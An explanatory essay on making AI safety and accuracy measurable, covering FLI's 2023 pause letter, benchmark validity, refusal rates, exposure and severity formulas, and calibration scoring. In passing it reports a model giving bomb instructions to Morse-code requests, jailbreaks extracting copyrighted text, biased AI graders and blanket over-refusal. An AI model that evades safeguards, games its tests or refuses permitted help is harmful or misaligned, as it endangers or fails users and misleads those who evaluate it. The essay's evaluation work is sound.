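# Making AI safety, accuracy, robustness, interpretability, loyalty and trustworthiness measurable as development goals

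## The 2023 call and what it left undefined

Making a word like "safe" or "accurate" measurable means turning it into a goal that a developer either meets or misses, and that someone else can check. Engineers did this long ago for bridges, medicines and car brakes, but much of the work remains to be done for AI systems. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, lists eight such words and is a convenient starting point. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023 and had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

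The main demand was that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Most relevant here, the institute wrote that research and development should turn to making today's systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

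The call defines none of its eight adjectives. "Safe" comes closest to having a definition, because of the phrase about reasonable doubt, but that phrase comes from criminal trials, where it tells a jury only how sure it has to be. The jury also has a statute that defines the crime, while the call has no equivalent definition of safety. In a footnote, the institute cites a principle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk", but "appropriately" and "unreasonable" are also undefined. The word "more" gives a direction but no amount, so a lab that cut its model's error rate by a hundredth of a percentage point would have made the model more accurate.

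Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which again defined none of the eight qualities. The institute did respond to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It replied that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how powerful the resulting model is, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. This is the right kind of answer, though it gives no number. The institute therefore offered a proxy and the outline of a limit for the one quality it wanted labs to hold back, but neither a proxy nor a limit for the eight it wanted more of. This is probably because computation, unlike loyalty, comes in units that can be counted.

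### The policy paper of April 2023

*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's recommendations for governments, came out three weeks after the letter and partly filled in what the letter had left undefined. It called for third-party audits "across a range of benchmarks", which are fixed sets of test items with scoring rules. Accredited auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before anyone could deploy them. The proposal therefore specifies who judges a system, when they judge it, and the penalty for not being certified, which is exclusion from the market. Its footnotes cite existing tests, including MACHIAVELLI, which scores AI systems for power-seeking and ethical violations.

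The paper does not specify a passing score. A developer would get the certificate by demonstrating "appropriate measures" against risk and disclosing any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", but the institute did not say who decides which risks are tolerable.

Some of the adjectives are described in a passage about which research governments should fund. Robustness and assurance, for instance, are about systems that "can perform reliably in unexpected circumstances", and interpretability is about getting opaque models to report the logic behind their output in terms people can follow. These are decent definitions, but they set no standard that a developer could fail to meet.

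Loyalty came closest to having a standard. Where an AI system helps a fiduciary (a person with a legal duty to act in a client's interest, such as a lawyer or financial adviser), the institute wanted proof that the system will observe duties of loyalty and care "comparable to their human counterparts". Such a system can at least be compared with a competent human adviser, but outside these professions people still disagree about whom a system should be loyal to. The paper also sets one specific number for safety, that at least 25% of the resources of any future national AI labs should go to technical safety projects. This is a spending target that a government could meet without any system becoming safer.

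### The complaint that the letter was vague

Critics noticed the vagueness at once. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, liked the idea of a pause but said in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) that "the letter is vague and doesn't take the regulatory problems seriously". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the proposal "very vague and ineffective" in Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. She preferred rules requiring developers to disclose more about training data and capabilities. Axbom's *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic* adds that it was unclear who would verify that no lab was working on something stronger than GPT-4, or how they would do it.

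These critics were discussing the pause and its enforcement, and none of them singled out the eight adjectives in these remarks, but their complaint applies to the adjectives at least as well.

My guess is that vague wording helps open letters collect signatures, though. For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT course paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, heard back from 37 and spoke with 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and the paper was not peer-reviewed, but the findings fit that guess. If the institute had demanded a specific error rate by a specific month, some of those people would presumably have objected to the figure. Fortune (2026) also found the language of a July 2026 letter by AI company employees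 "slightly vague."

The Future of Life Institute replied, in effect, that the missing content would be worked out during the pause. It said its central hope was that the racing companies would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely, and it conceded that the whole programme would take longer than six months. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed designing safety standards and developing the capacity to audit algorithms among the things that a pause would allow time for. According to Vice, Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning pioneer whom the institute had consulted on the text, similarly told reporters that governments and other oversight bodies needed the break to understand, audit and verify these systems.

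This reply is fair up to a point, since a two-page letter couldn't be expected to contain standards that no one had yet written. But the letter put off the definitions until a pause that didn't happen. On 30 May 2023, in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, the Future of Life Institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

### Property, measure and target

Car brakes illustrate what the labs would have had to write down. Good braking is a *property*, a quality that people want before anyone has said how to measure it. A *measure* is a defined procedure that yields a number or a verdict. For brakes, the procedure might be to drive at 100 km/h on dry, level asphalt with two adults aboard, press the pedal to the floor, and record the stopping distance in metres. A *target* is a value of the measure to reach by a set date, as judged by a named party. For example, the target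 might be 38 metres or less by the day next year's model goes on sale, as judged by an independent test track.

It is useful to distinguish the property, the measure and the target because each can change while the others stay the same. If a carmaker fits better tyres for the test day, the measured stopping distance shortens even though the brakes are the same. A car can also meet its target by stopping in 38 metres on dry asphalt but still slide on wet leaves, because the measure misses part of the property. Tightening the target to 36 metres would not fix this. The sentence with the eight adjectives is like saying "cars should brake better", which names a property but gives no measure or target.

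A complete goal has seven parts. The table gives an example of each for an imaginary assistant that answers customers' questions about fees on a bank's website. The numbers are illustrative. The table also shows how much of each part the institute had provided by the end of April 2023.

| Part of the goal | Example: the bank's fee assistant | In the institute's letter and policy paper |
|---|---|---|
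| System covered | The assistant as customers meet it on 1 June: model, instructions, fee table, filters | "Today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems"; for audits, high-risk and general-purpose systems |
| Property | Accuracy about fees | Eight adjectives |
| Measure | Share of 2,000 real customer questions where the answer agrees with the published fees | A few existing benchmarks, as examples for risk audits |
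| Threshold | At least 99% | None |
| Date | 1 June, a month before launch | Before deployment |
| Judge | An outside firm that picks the questions and keeps them secret | Accredited third-party auditors |
| What follows from a miss | The launch waits, and the firm tests again with new questions | No certificate, so no deployment |

Each part removes a way to succeed without improving anything. If the goal has no date, the developer can never miss it. A developer who judges its own results can decide, after seeing the answers, that a fee quoted without tax was close enough. And if missing the goal has no consequences, the bank can launch at 91% and promise to improve later.

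The right-hand column has the least detail in the middle rows, on the measure and the threshold, and that weakens the rows below. An auditor may have the power to refuse a certificate, but without a numerical threshold the decision is left to the auditor's discretion, and the developer will dispute it.

### Why the deployed system is the thing to measure

The first row of the table needs more care than it seems to. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference on AI safety in Singapore, distinguishes an AI *model* from an AI *system*. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system joins one or more models to other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The bank's customers deal only with the system. If the bank forgets to update the fee table that the assistant looks up, the assistant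 will fluently quote last year's fees, and a test of the model alone would not reveal the error.

Components added to a model can make the system safer or less safe than the model alone. A filter may catch harmful answers, while tools can let the model do more harm. For example, a model that could only give bad advice about a payment can make the payment itself once it has access to the payment system. Where the system ends is also partly a matter of choice. Song and colleagues note that the place of an external filter for bioweapons questions in their scheme depends on whether one counts the filter as part of the system. Two honest testers could therefore report different results for what both call the same AI, so a goal has to list the system's components.

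One reason to test the bare model as well is that it can be separated from the other parts of the system. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in March 2023 somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA model onto the internet, where anyone could copy it. A model that is leaked, or that its developer publishes on purpose, comes without the developer's filters. In such cases the bare model should have its own goal, alongside the one for the deployed system, because some users have only the bare model.

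Song and colleagues want safety assessments to also cover the organisation around the system, for instance whether a company that discovers worrying behaviour has a procedure for telling senior leadership, and whether the whole arrangement keeps working when a person makes a mistake or a component fails. That is sensible for a nuclear plant and probably for a frontier AI lab. The bank can limit its assessment to whatever changes the answer a customer gets.

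### The missing measurement science

Even a goal with all seven parts needs a good measure, and researchers report a gap in measurement. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the Singapore conference in April 2025, and the list of contributors includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and government safety institutes. The planning committee included Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as well as Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on its letter. Two years after the letter, some of the people involved in it were asking for the tools needed to measure the eight qualities it listed.

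According to Song and colleagues, researchers have only recently begun to study metrology, the science of measurement, for AI risk. They write that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". If braking tests had these faults, every laboratory would use a different road, the same laboratory would get a different braking distance on Tuesday than on Monday, and the instrument couldn't distinguish 38 metres from 45. Song and colleagues give the example of evaluations of the values that AI systems express, where simple choices in experimental design can produce very different results.

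They also find that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak in validity, meaning how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A good score may reflect skill with the test format more than the ability in question, or may not carry over to real use. The test may also fail to capture the abstract concept in its name, a particular danger with concepts like deception or power-seeking. Tests also have gaps in coverage. One recent system consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code, and this was discovered only after release. According to the document, current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful behaviour.

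Measurement is still worthwhile despite these problems, and Song and colleagues make an economic case for improving it. They argue that better metrology would make comparisons between systems more reliable and reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, if a braking test can be off by five metres, a carmaker that must guarantee a stopping distance of 38 metres has to build a car that stops in 33.

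## Defining a property and choosing a measure, with safety as the example

The bank's fee assistant is easy to test for accuracy, because the bank publishes its fees and anyone can compare an answer with them. Nobody publishes a list of safe answers. A developer who wants a goal for safety has to build the equivalent, in four steps:

1. Say which harm or benefit the property stands for, and for whom.
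2. List what an observer would see if the system caused the harm or prevented it.
3. Choose a measure that scores those observations.
4. Test whether the measure tracks the property, so that systems with better scores really do less harm.

Starting at step 3 with an existing test risks defining "safety" as whatever that test measures. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. Anthropic's earlier *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many existing test suites as limited indicators of what models can do or how safe they are.

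### Which harm, and what would show it

Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measurement of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be. Safety is separate from capability, and a more capable model can be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 knows more and writes better than GPT-2, but it may be less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

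Even within one topic, "harm" covers different things. A user may ask how to hurt themselves, or may innocently ask for the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could injure them. A model can handle one of these requests well and the other badly, so each needs its own entry in step 1. Yu and colleagues also want benchmark developers to state whether they judge harm by expert opinion, a written policy or the views of the people affected.

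To illustrate the process, they built a small benchmark about American teenagers who talk to chatbots about their mental health. They chose a single country and age group because the risks differ between populations. The harm is roughly that a teenager in distress gets a poor response. For step 2, they wrote prompts in which the teenager states the problem outright, hints at it, brings it up within a role-play, or reveals it gradually over several messages. An observer can then see whether the model recognises the risk in each case and what it does next.

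AI agents act through tools as well as talk, so the list of observations has to be longer for them. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend recording what happens along the way, such as violations of the agent's constraints, as well as the final result. Suppose the bank gives its assistant access to accounts, and the assistant opens two other customers' accounts by mistake before reporting the right balance. It would pass a test that checked only the final answer.

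### Refusal rate and what it leaves out

The usual measure for step 3 is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is a proxy, and Anthropic's November 2026 advice explains where it goes wrong. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would score well on this measure without supporting anyone or directing them to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's post: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

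The refusal rate can be a poor proxy for safety. Suppose 50 of a test's 200 messages about self-harm ask for methods, and the other 150 come from people who are struggling and want to talk. Model A refuses all 200. Model B refuses the 50 requests for methods and answers the rest with sympathy and a helpline number. B is the better model, but it scores 25% to A's 100% if the scorer counts refusals over the whole set, and the two tie at 100% if the test includes only the requests for methods.

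Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance, which would separate A from B. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports an example from the same post. In cybersecurity, a model should withhold instructions for an attack but still explain how an organisation can protect itself. The rates of unnecessary refusal and harmful compliance still describe little of a conversation with a distressed teenager, since a curt answer and a kind one both count as "did not refuse". Yu and colleagues instead scored the responses on a scale psychologists designed to rate therapists who treat young people. Its five dimensions include whether the therapist builds an alliance with the patient and how well they respond to what the patient says.

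Anthropic also criticizes tests that consist of a single message. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. In the company's example, a user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the conversation as a whole shows that the user is preparing a romance scam. The company suggests having a second AI model play the user and react to the answers, and counting the whole conversation as a failure if the tested model responds inappropriately at any point.

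That is a sensible rule, but it makes the score depend on conversation length. If a model has an independent 2% chance of giving an unsafe response at each turn, it stays safe throughout a five-turn conversation 90% of the time and a twenty-turn one only 67% of the time. Two developers with equally safe models could report those two scores, so a goal that uses this measure has to specify the number of turns.

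### Checking that the measure tracks the property

Step 4 tests the validity that Song and colleagues found weak in many benchmarks. Psychologists call it *construct validity*, because they use "construct" for a quality, like intelligence or safety, that nobody can observe directly. Stopping distance has high construct validity as a measure of good braking. Refusal rate has some construct validity as a measure of safety, but a developer can maximize it and make the system worse, as model A shows.

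Yu and colleagues cite several recent studies of weak validity in AI tests, including *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and co-authors of several hundred language-model benchmarks. The tests' recurring faults are unclear definitions, measurements that do not match those definitions, and little argument for why a score should stand for the property. Safety tests have a further problem, which Yu and colleagues call a proxy of a proxy. The developer first replaces safety with a set of prompts, then replaces the model's responses with a number, and each step can lose information.

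A developer can check whether a measure is valid by comparing its results with expert judgement, other measures of the same property, and what happens when the system is in use.

Expert judgement is the most practical of these, and it matters most when an AI model does the grading. AI graders are cheap enough to use on thousands of conversations, but Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that they can miss harmful content and give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own developer. A grader may pass a response that contains dangerous instructions because it also contains a warning. The remedy is to have human experts grade a sample of the same responses and count how often their grades match the AI grader's.

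Yu and colleagues did this for their benchmark about teenagers, and the AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on 23 of 30 responses (77%). The sample is small, but the disagreements are informative. Most arose where the expert inferred a meaning that the text did not state, which is a weakness here because teenagers often hint at what they mean.

Comparing a measure with others is cheaper still, because it needs no experts. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for harmful activity right after responding. The company compared these self-assessments with the results of a more expensive classifier, a separate program that does the same job. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, for the model Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority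 ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These figures look good, but their usefulness in practice depends on how rare harmful conversations are. If the classifier flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, the self-assessment would catch 78 of those. If the 1% is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, it would also flag 999 others, and more than nine in ten of the cases sent to reviewers would be false alarms. Agreement between two automatic measures is also limited evidence that they are accurate, since they would still agree on threats written in slang if both missed them.

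A related check is to change a detail of the test that should not affect the score. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions or reorder the answer options. Reordering the options does not make a model more dangerous, so if its score changes, the test is partly measuring something other than safety.

The best way to check a measure is to compare it with outcomes, but few people do. Yu and colleagues cite MEDFAIR, a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, as a rare case where researchers linked their metrics to established measures of clinical performance. Their own benchmark has no such link, and they say that it does not estimate clinical outcomes. Following up with teenagers after a conversation about self-harm would require consent and clinicians, but the bank could easily compare its test scores with customer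 complaints. If version 2 of the assistant scores higher than version 1 but customers complain about wrong fees just as often, the bank should suspect its test.

The comparison also has to suit the claim. Kumari reports that Anthropic wants developers to separate observational tests, which describe how a model behaves, from causal tests, which establish whether a particular change caused a difference in behavior. A developer who says "our new training made the model safer" is making a causal claim and needs to test the same model with and without the training. Some evaluations run with the usual safeguards switched off, so their results describe only the model without them. Such tests can be hazardous. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the evaluations that give models access to the internet.

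Above all, Anthropic asks developers to define what they want to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report how uncertain the results are. Anthropic has an interest here because it sells the models it tests. Still, most of the advice would make its own tests harder to pass, which is some reason to trust it.

### The case for simple measures

A refusal rate is still useful, because a developer can run a fixed list of harmful prompts overnight on every new version of a model for almost nothing. A panel of psychologists reading long conversations costs far more, and few companies could convene one every week. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* argues that evaluations reveal problems and changes in behaviour before they affect users. Teams without evaluations learn about problems from their customers, and then create new faults when they fix old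 ones.

Simple measures are also easier to repeat. When an AI model plays the user, every conversation develops differently, so a change in the score may come from the simulated user rather than the system being tested. With a fixed list, at least the prompts stay the same. Two developers who use the same list and scoring rule can also compare their results, which they cannot do if each has its own panel and its own definition of a good response.

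A team can reasonably use a measure that is easy to run as an alarm. If the refusal rate for weapons requests drops from 99% to 90% between Monday and Tuesday, something has gone wrong, and the team can start looking for the cause without a perfect definition of safety. But the decision to launch should rest on a more laborious measure that has passed the checks above. The team should repeat those checks from time to time, because a proxy that tracked the property in one model may not track it in the next, particularly once developers have started training models to score well on it.

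### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues show how far current practice is from these four steps. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for papers whose titles or abstracts mention benchmarks together with words such as "safety", "alignment", "bias" or "privacy". They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark, then coded the rest by hand, in batches, until no new patterns appeared. This happened after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another cross-checked it.

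| What the benchmark does | Number out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks that researchers already know, with predefined prompts | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
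| Grades how severe a harm is | 36 | 17% |
| Grades severity and justifies the grades | 14 | 7% |

The 38% figure is the most damaging for anyone who wants to set a goal. Without a definition of harm from outside the benchmark, such as one in a regulation or clinical standard, a developer who fails the test can object that the benchmark's definition is odd, and there is no way to settle the dispute.

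The pass-or-fail rates treat all failures alike. A model that produces ten mild insults in a thousand attempts gets the same score as one that produces ten working recipes for a poison. Severity grades would separate the two models, but only 36 benchmarks grade severity, and most of those give no good reason for their grades. Some rely on the researchers' own judgement or on labels from another AI model, which leaves it unclear whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2 or a hundred times as bad.

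The 81% is easier to defend. Of the remaining 40 benchmarks, 33 look for new ways to trigger risks that people already anticipate, five test for problems that are known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, and two look for entirely unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues consider this a serious imbalance, since undiscovered failures can also hurt people. They are right, but nobody can set a threshold for a harm that hasn't been identified, so a developer's targets will nearly always be about known risks. It is a mistake to call a system "safe" because it has met those targets, when it has only passed tests for specific risks such as bias and weapons requests. Since the search for new risks can't have a pass mark, it needs its own staff and budget.

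The individual percentages are only rough guides. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, and they chose benchmarks to cover the range of methods rather than sampling at random. Their definition of safety is also very broad. The set includes MEDFAIR, which tests medical image classifiers, so multi-turn conversation does not apply to it. The share of tests with single-turn interactions could be noticeably different from 68% if only chatbot tests were counted.

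### From refusal rate to exposure

One of the review's recommendations comes with a formula. A refusal rate tells a developer how a model responds to a harmful request but not how often such requests arrive. Yu and colleagues combine the two:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × how often such requests occur

The result is the expected share of all queries that end in harmful content. One example is the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark that sorts harmful requests into categories, and the frequencies come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests, so 2.2% got through. Such requests made up 0.05% of the traffic, so the expected share of queries that end in harmful self-harm content is 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or 11 in every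 million.

The table below gives all four categories per million queries, with the exposure recomputed from the paper's inputs next to the published exposure.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million queries | Exposure, recomputed | Exposure, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 500 | 11 | about 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1,400 | 69 | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 7,900 | 1,533 | about 11,500 |
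| Sexual content | 0.848 | 59,300 | 9,014 | about 1,200 |

The formula reproduces the printed results for self-harm and hate, but not those for violence and sexual content. The third version of the paper still contains the error. A chart in its appendix reverses the main table's refusal rates for the two categories, showing 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence. With those rates, the formula gives 11,504 for sexual content and 1,201 for violence, whereas the paper prints 11,504 for violence and 1,201 for sexual content. The main table has therefore most likely swapped both the refusal rates and the results of the two categories, though only the original AIR 2024 data could confirm this.

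The swap changes the conclusion. Sexual content has the highest exposure whichever refusal rates are right, at six to ten times that of violence, and the appendix text also ranks it highest. The main text ranks violence first, so a developer who used it to set priorities would start with the wrong category.

The general point holds despite the mistake. All four refusal rates are above 0.8, which would look like similar performance on an ordinary leaderboard, but the exposures differ by a factor of about 800. Within a single category, though, the formula adds nothing to a comparison between models, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same frequency. A developer who only wants to know whether the new version handles self-harm requests better than the old one can just compare their refusal rates.

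The formula also has the faults of its inputs. It counts every refusal as safe and every other response as harmful, so model A from the self-harm example would have an exposure of zero. Yu and colleagues concede that WildChat is not a representative sample. It also records what people asked ChatGPT, while the refusal rates are for a different company's model, whose users may ask for other things. The benchmark's prompts may also be harder or easier to refuse than real users' prompts. The results are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, and Yu and colleagues claim no more than that.

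### Adding severity

Ranking by exposure alone would make sexual content about 800 times as pressing as self-harm. Few people would accept that ranking, because one conversation about self-harm can end in a death. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity as a third factor, defining expected harm as the failure rate times the frequency times the severity of each failure.

Yu and colleagues work through an example about copyright, where court awards put a price on the harm. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of WildChat queries use known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, so the platform would see 36,500 attempts a year. When testers used jailbreaks to request copyrighted material, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo complied 0.6% of the time, which gives 219 failures. Roughly 0.2%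 of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, so the platform can expect 0.44 lawsuits a year. At a typical award of $31,591, the expected cost is about $13,800 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten or half of one and arrive at $10,000.

Several of these inputs are unreliable. Most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright, so the 1% is probably too high. The 0.2% is the number of American copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices in one database, but most infringing chatbot answers will never prompt a notice. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is well below the ordinary average because a few awards are enormous. The calculation is still useful because anyone who disagrees with the answer can point to the factor they would change.

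Harm to teenagers has no market price, so for their mental-health benchmark Yu and colleagues took severity from a clinical assessment with four levels of urgency. After consulting experts, they gave the levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They calculated a monthly burden by multiplying the estimated number of conversations by the severity of the scenario and by how far the model's responses fell short on the therapist scale. For conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, the burden was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.

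This sounds like a verdict on the two models, but it mostly reflects how many teenagers use each product. The researchers put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The two models gave responses below the "good" level equally often, in 12.5% of cases. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for the OpenAI model and 0.52 for Anthropic's, so per conversation the OpenAI model did somewhat better. (The row for Google's Gemini model needs checking. By the paper's formula, a reach of 10% should produce about 7,800 conversations a month, and the table has 14,000.)

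Which of these numbers belongs in a goal depends on who is setting it. A health regulator with one inspector should look at the total burden and send the inspector to OpenAI, where most of the teenagers are. A developer should set its target using the figure per conversation, because it could meet a target for the total by losing customers.

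## Accuracy: counting errors, abstentions and confidence

A tester can measure accuracy by dividing the number of right answers by the number of questions, which looks easier than measuring safety. But the result depends on which questions the tester asks, who decides what the right answers are, and how the tester scores "I don't know".

Different questions can produce very different scores. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but erred 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A developer could therefore halve its reported error rate just by rewording the test.

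Few systems can be tested against an answer key as clear as the bank's published fees. In law or medicine, an expert usually has to write the answer key, and a second expert may disagree with parts of it.

Testers also score abstentions in opposite ways. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a justified abstention as accurate. Its stress test consists of 100 questions that the model should decline for lack of evidence, so a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%. Most popular benchmarks treat every abstention as a failure, so the same program would score zero on them.

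### Calibration

A system can abstain at the right moments only if its confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is correct. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

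A common way to compute this is the *expected calibration error*. The tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 points |
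| 75% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 percentage points. Most of it comes from the middle group, where the system is overconfident.

A low calibration error does not make a system useful. A system that reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right has zero calibration error, but the user cannot tell which answers to check. Calibration can also get worse during development. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The charts show good calibration after pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

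Many assistants never state a percentage, so their answers can't be grouped by stated confidence. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses a risk-coverage curve for such systems. The tester starts with a strict threshold, so the model answers only a few questions, then loosens it step by step. At each step the tester records the *coverage* (the share of questions answered) and the share of those answers that are wrong. A low curve means the model mostly abstains on questions it would have got wrong.

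### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing is the best strategy, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always scores zero.

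Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so a scoring rule that favours guessing will favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at best. They conclude that adding a few special tests for made-up answers will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

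More training data would not remove the need to abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to have an error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at least as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer.

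The proposed remedy is to put the scoring rule in the question. The system is told a confidence level *t*, and the tester gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the system does best by answering when its confidence exceeds *t* and abstaining otherwise. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a system that is 75% sure can expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence.)

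Suppose two systems take a test of 100 questions at *t* = 0.75:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 45 |
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Penalised score | 60 − 40 × 3 = −60 | 50 − 5 × 3 = 35 |

A scores higher than B on plain accuracy but much lower on the penalised score, where it does worse than a program that always abstains. A and B could be the same model with different instructions. If B guessed on its 45 unanswered questions and got ten right, its results would match A's exactly. Its accuracy would rise by ten points, but its users would get 35 more wrong answers.

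Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether stating the penalty for wrong answers changes which version of a model scores better. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from 2024, and four models that newer ones have since replaced. The cautious version of each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. When the questions stated how errors would count, the cautious version scored higher for all four models at every penalty.

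In the experiment, stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the double check.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores can penalise a useful change, but it does not show that developers would adopt the new scoring or that models trained on it would be more careful in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty and guess the rest of the time. None of the three categories fits an answer like "probably €5, but check", which may be the most helpful reply.

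Choosing *t* is difficult for a general benchmark because the cost of an error depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the capacity of a lift. The choice is much easier for a deployed system with one job. If the bank thinks that one wrong fee does as much harm as nine right ones do good, the penalty is 9 and *t* is 0.9.

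### Current error and abstention rates

SimpleQA is now mostly of historical interest as a factuality test. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a current test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalised score at *t* = 0.5.

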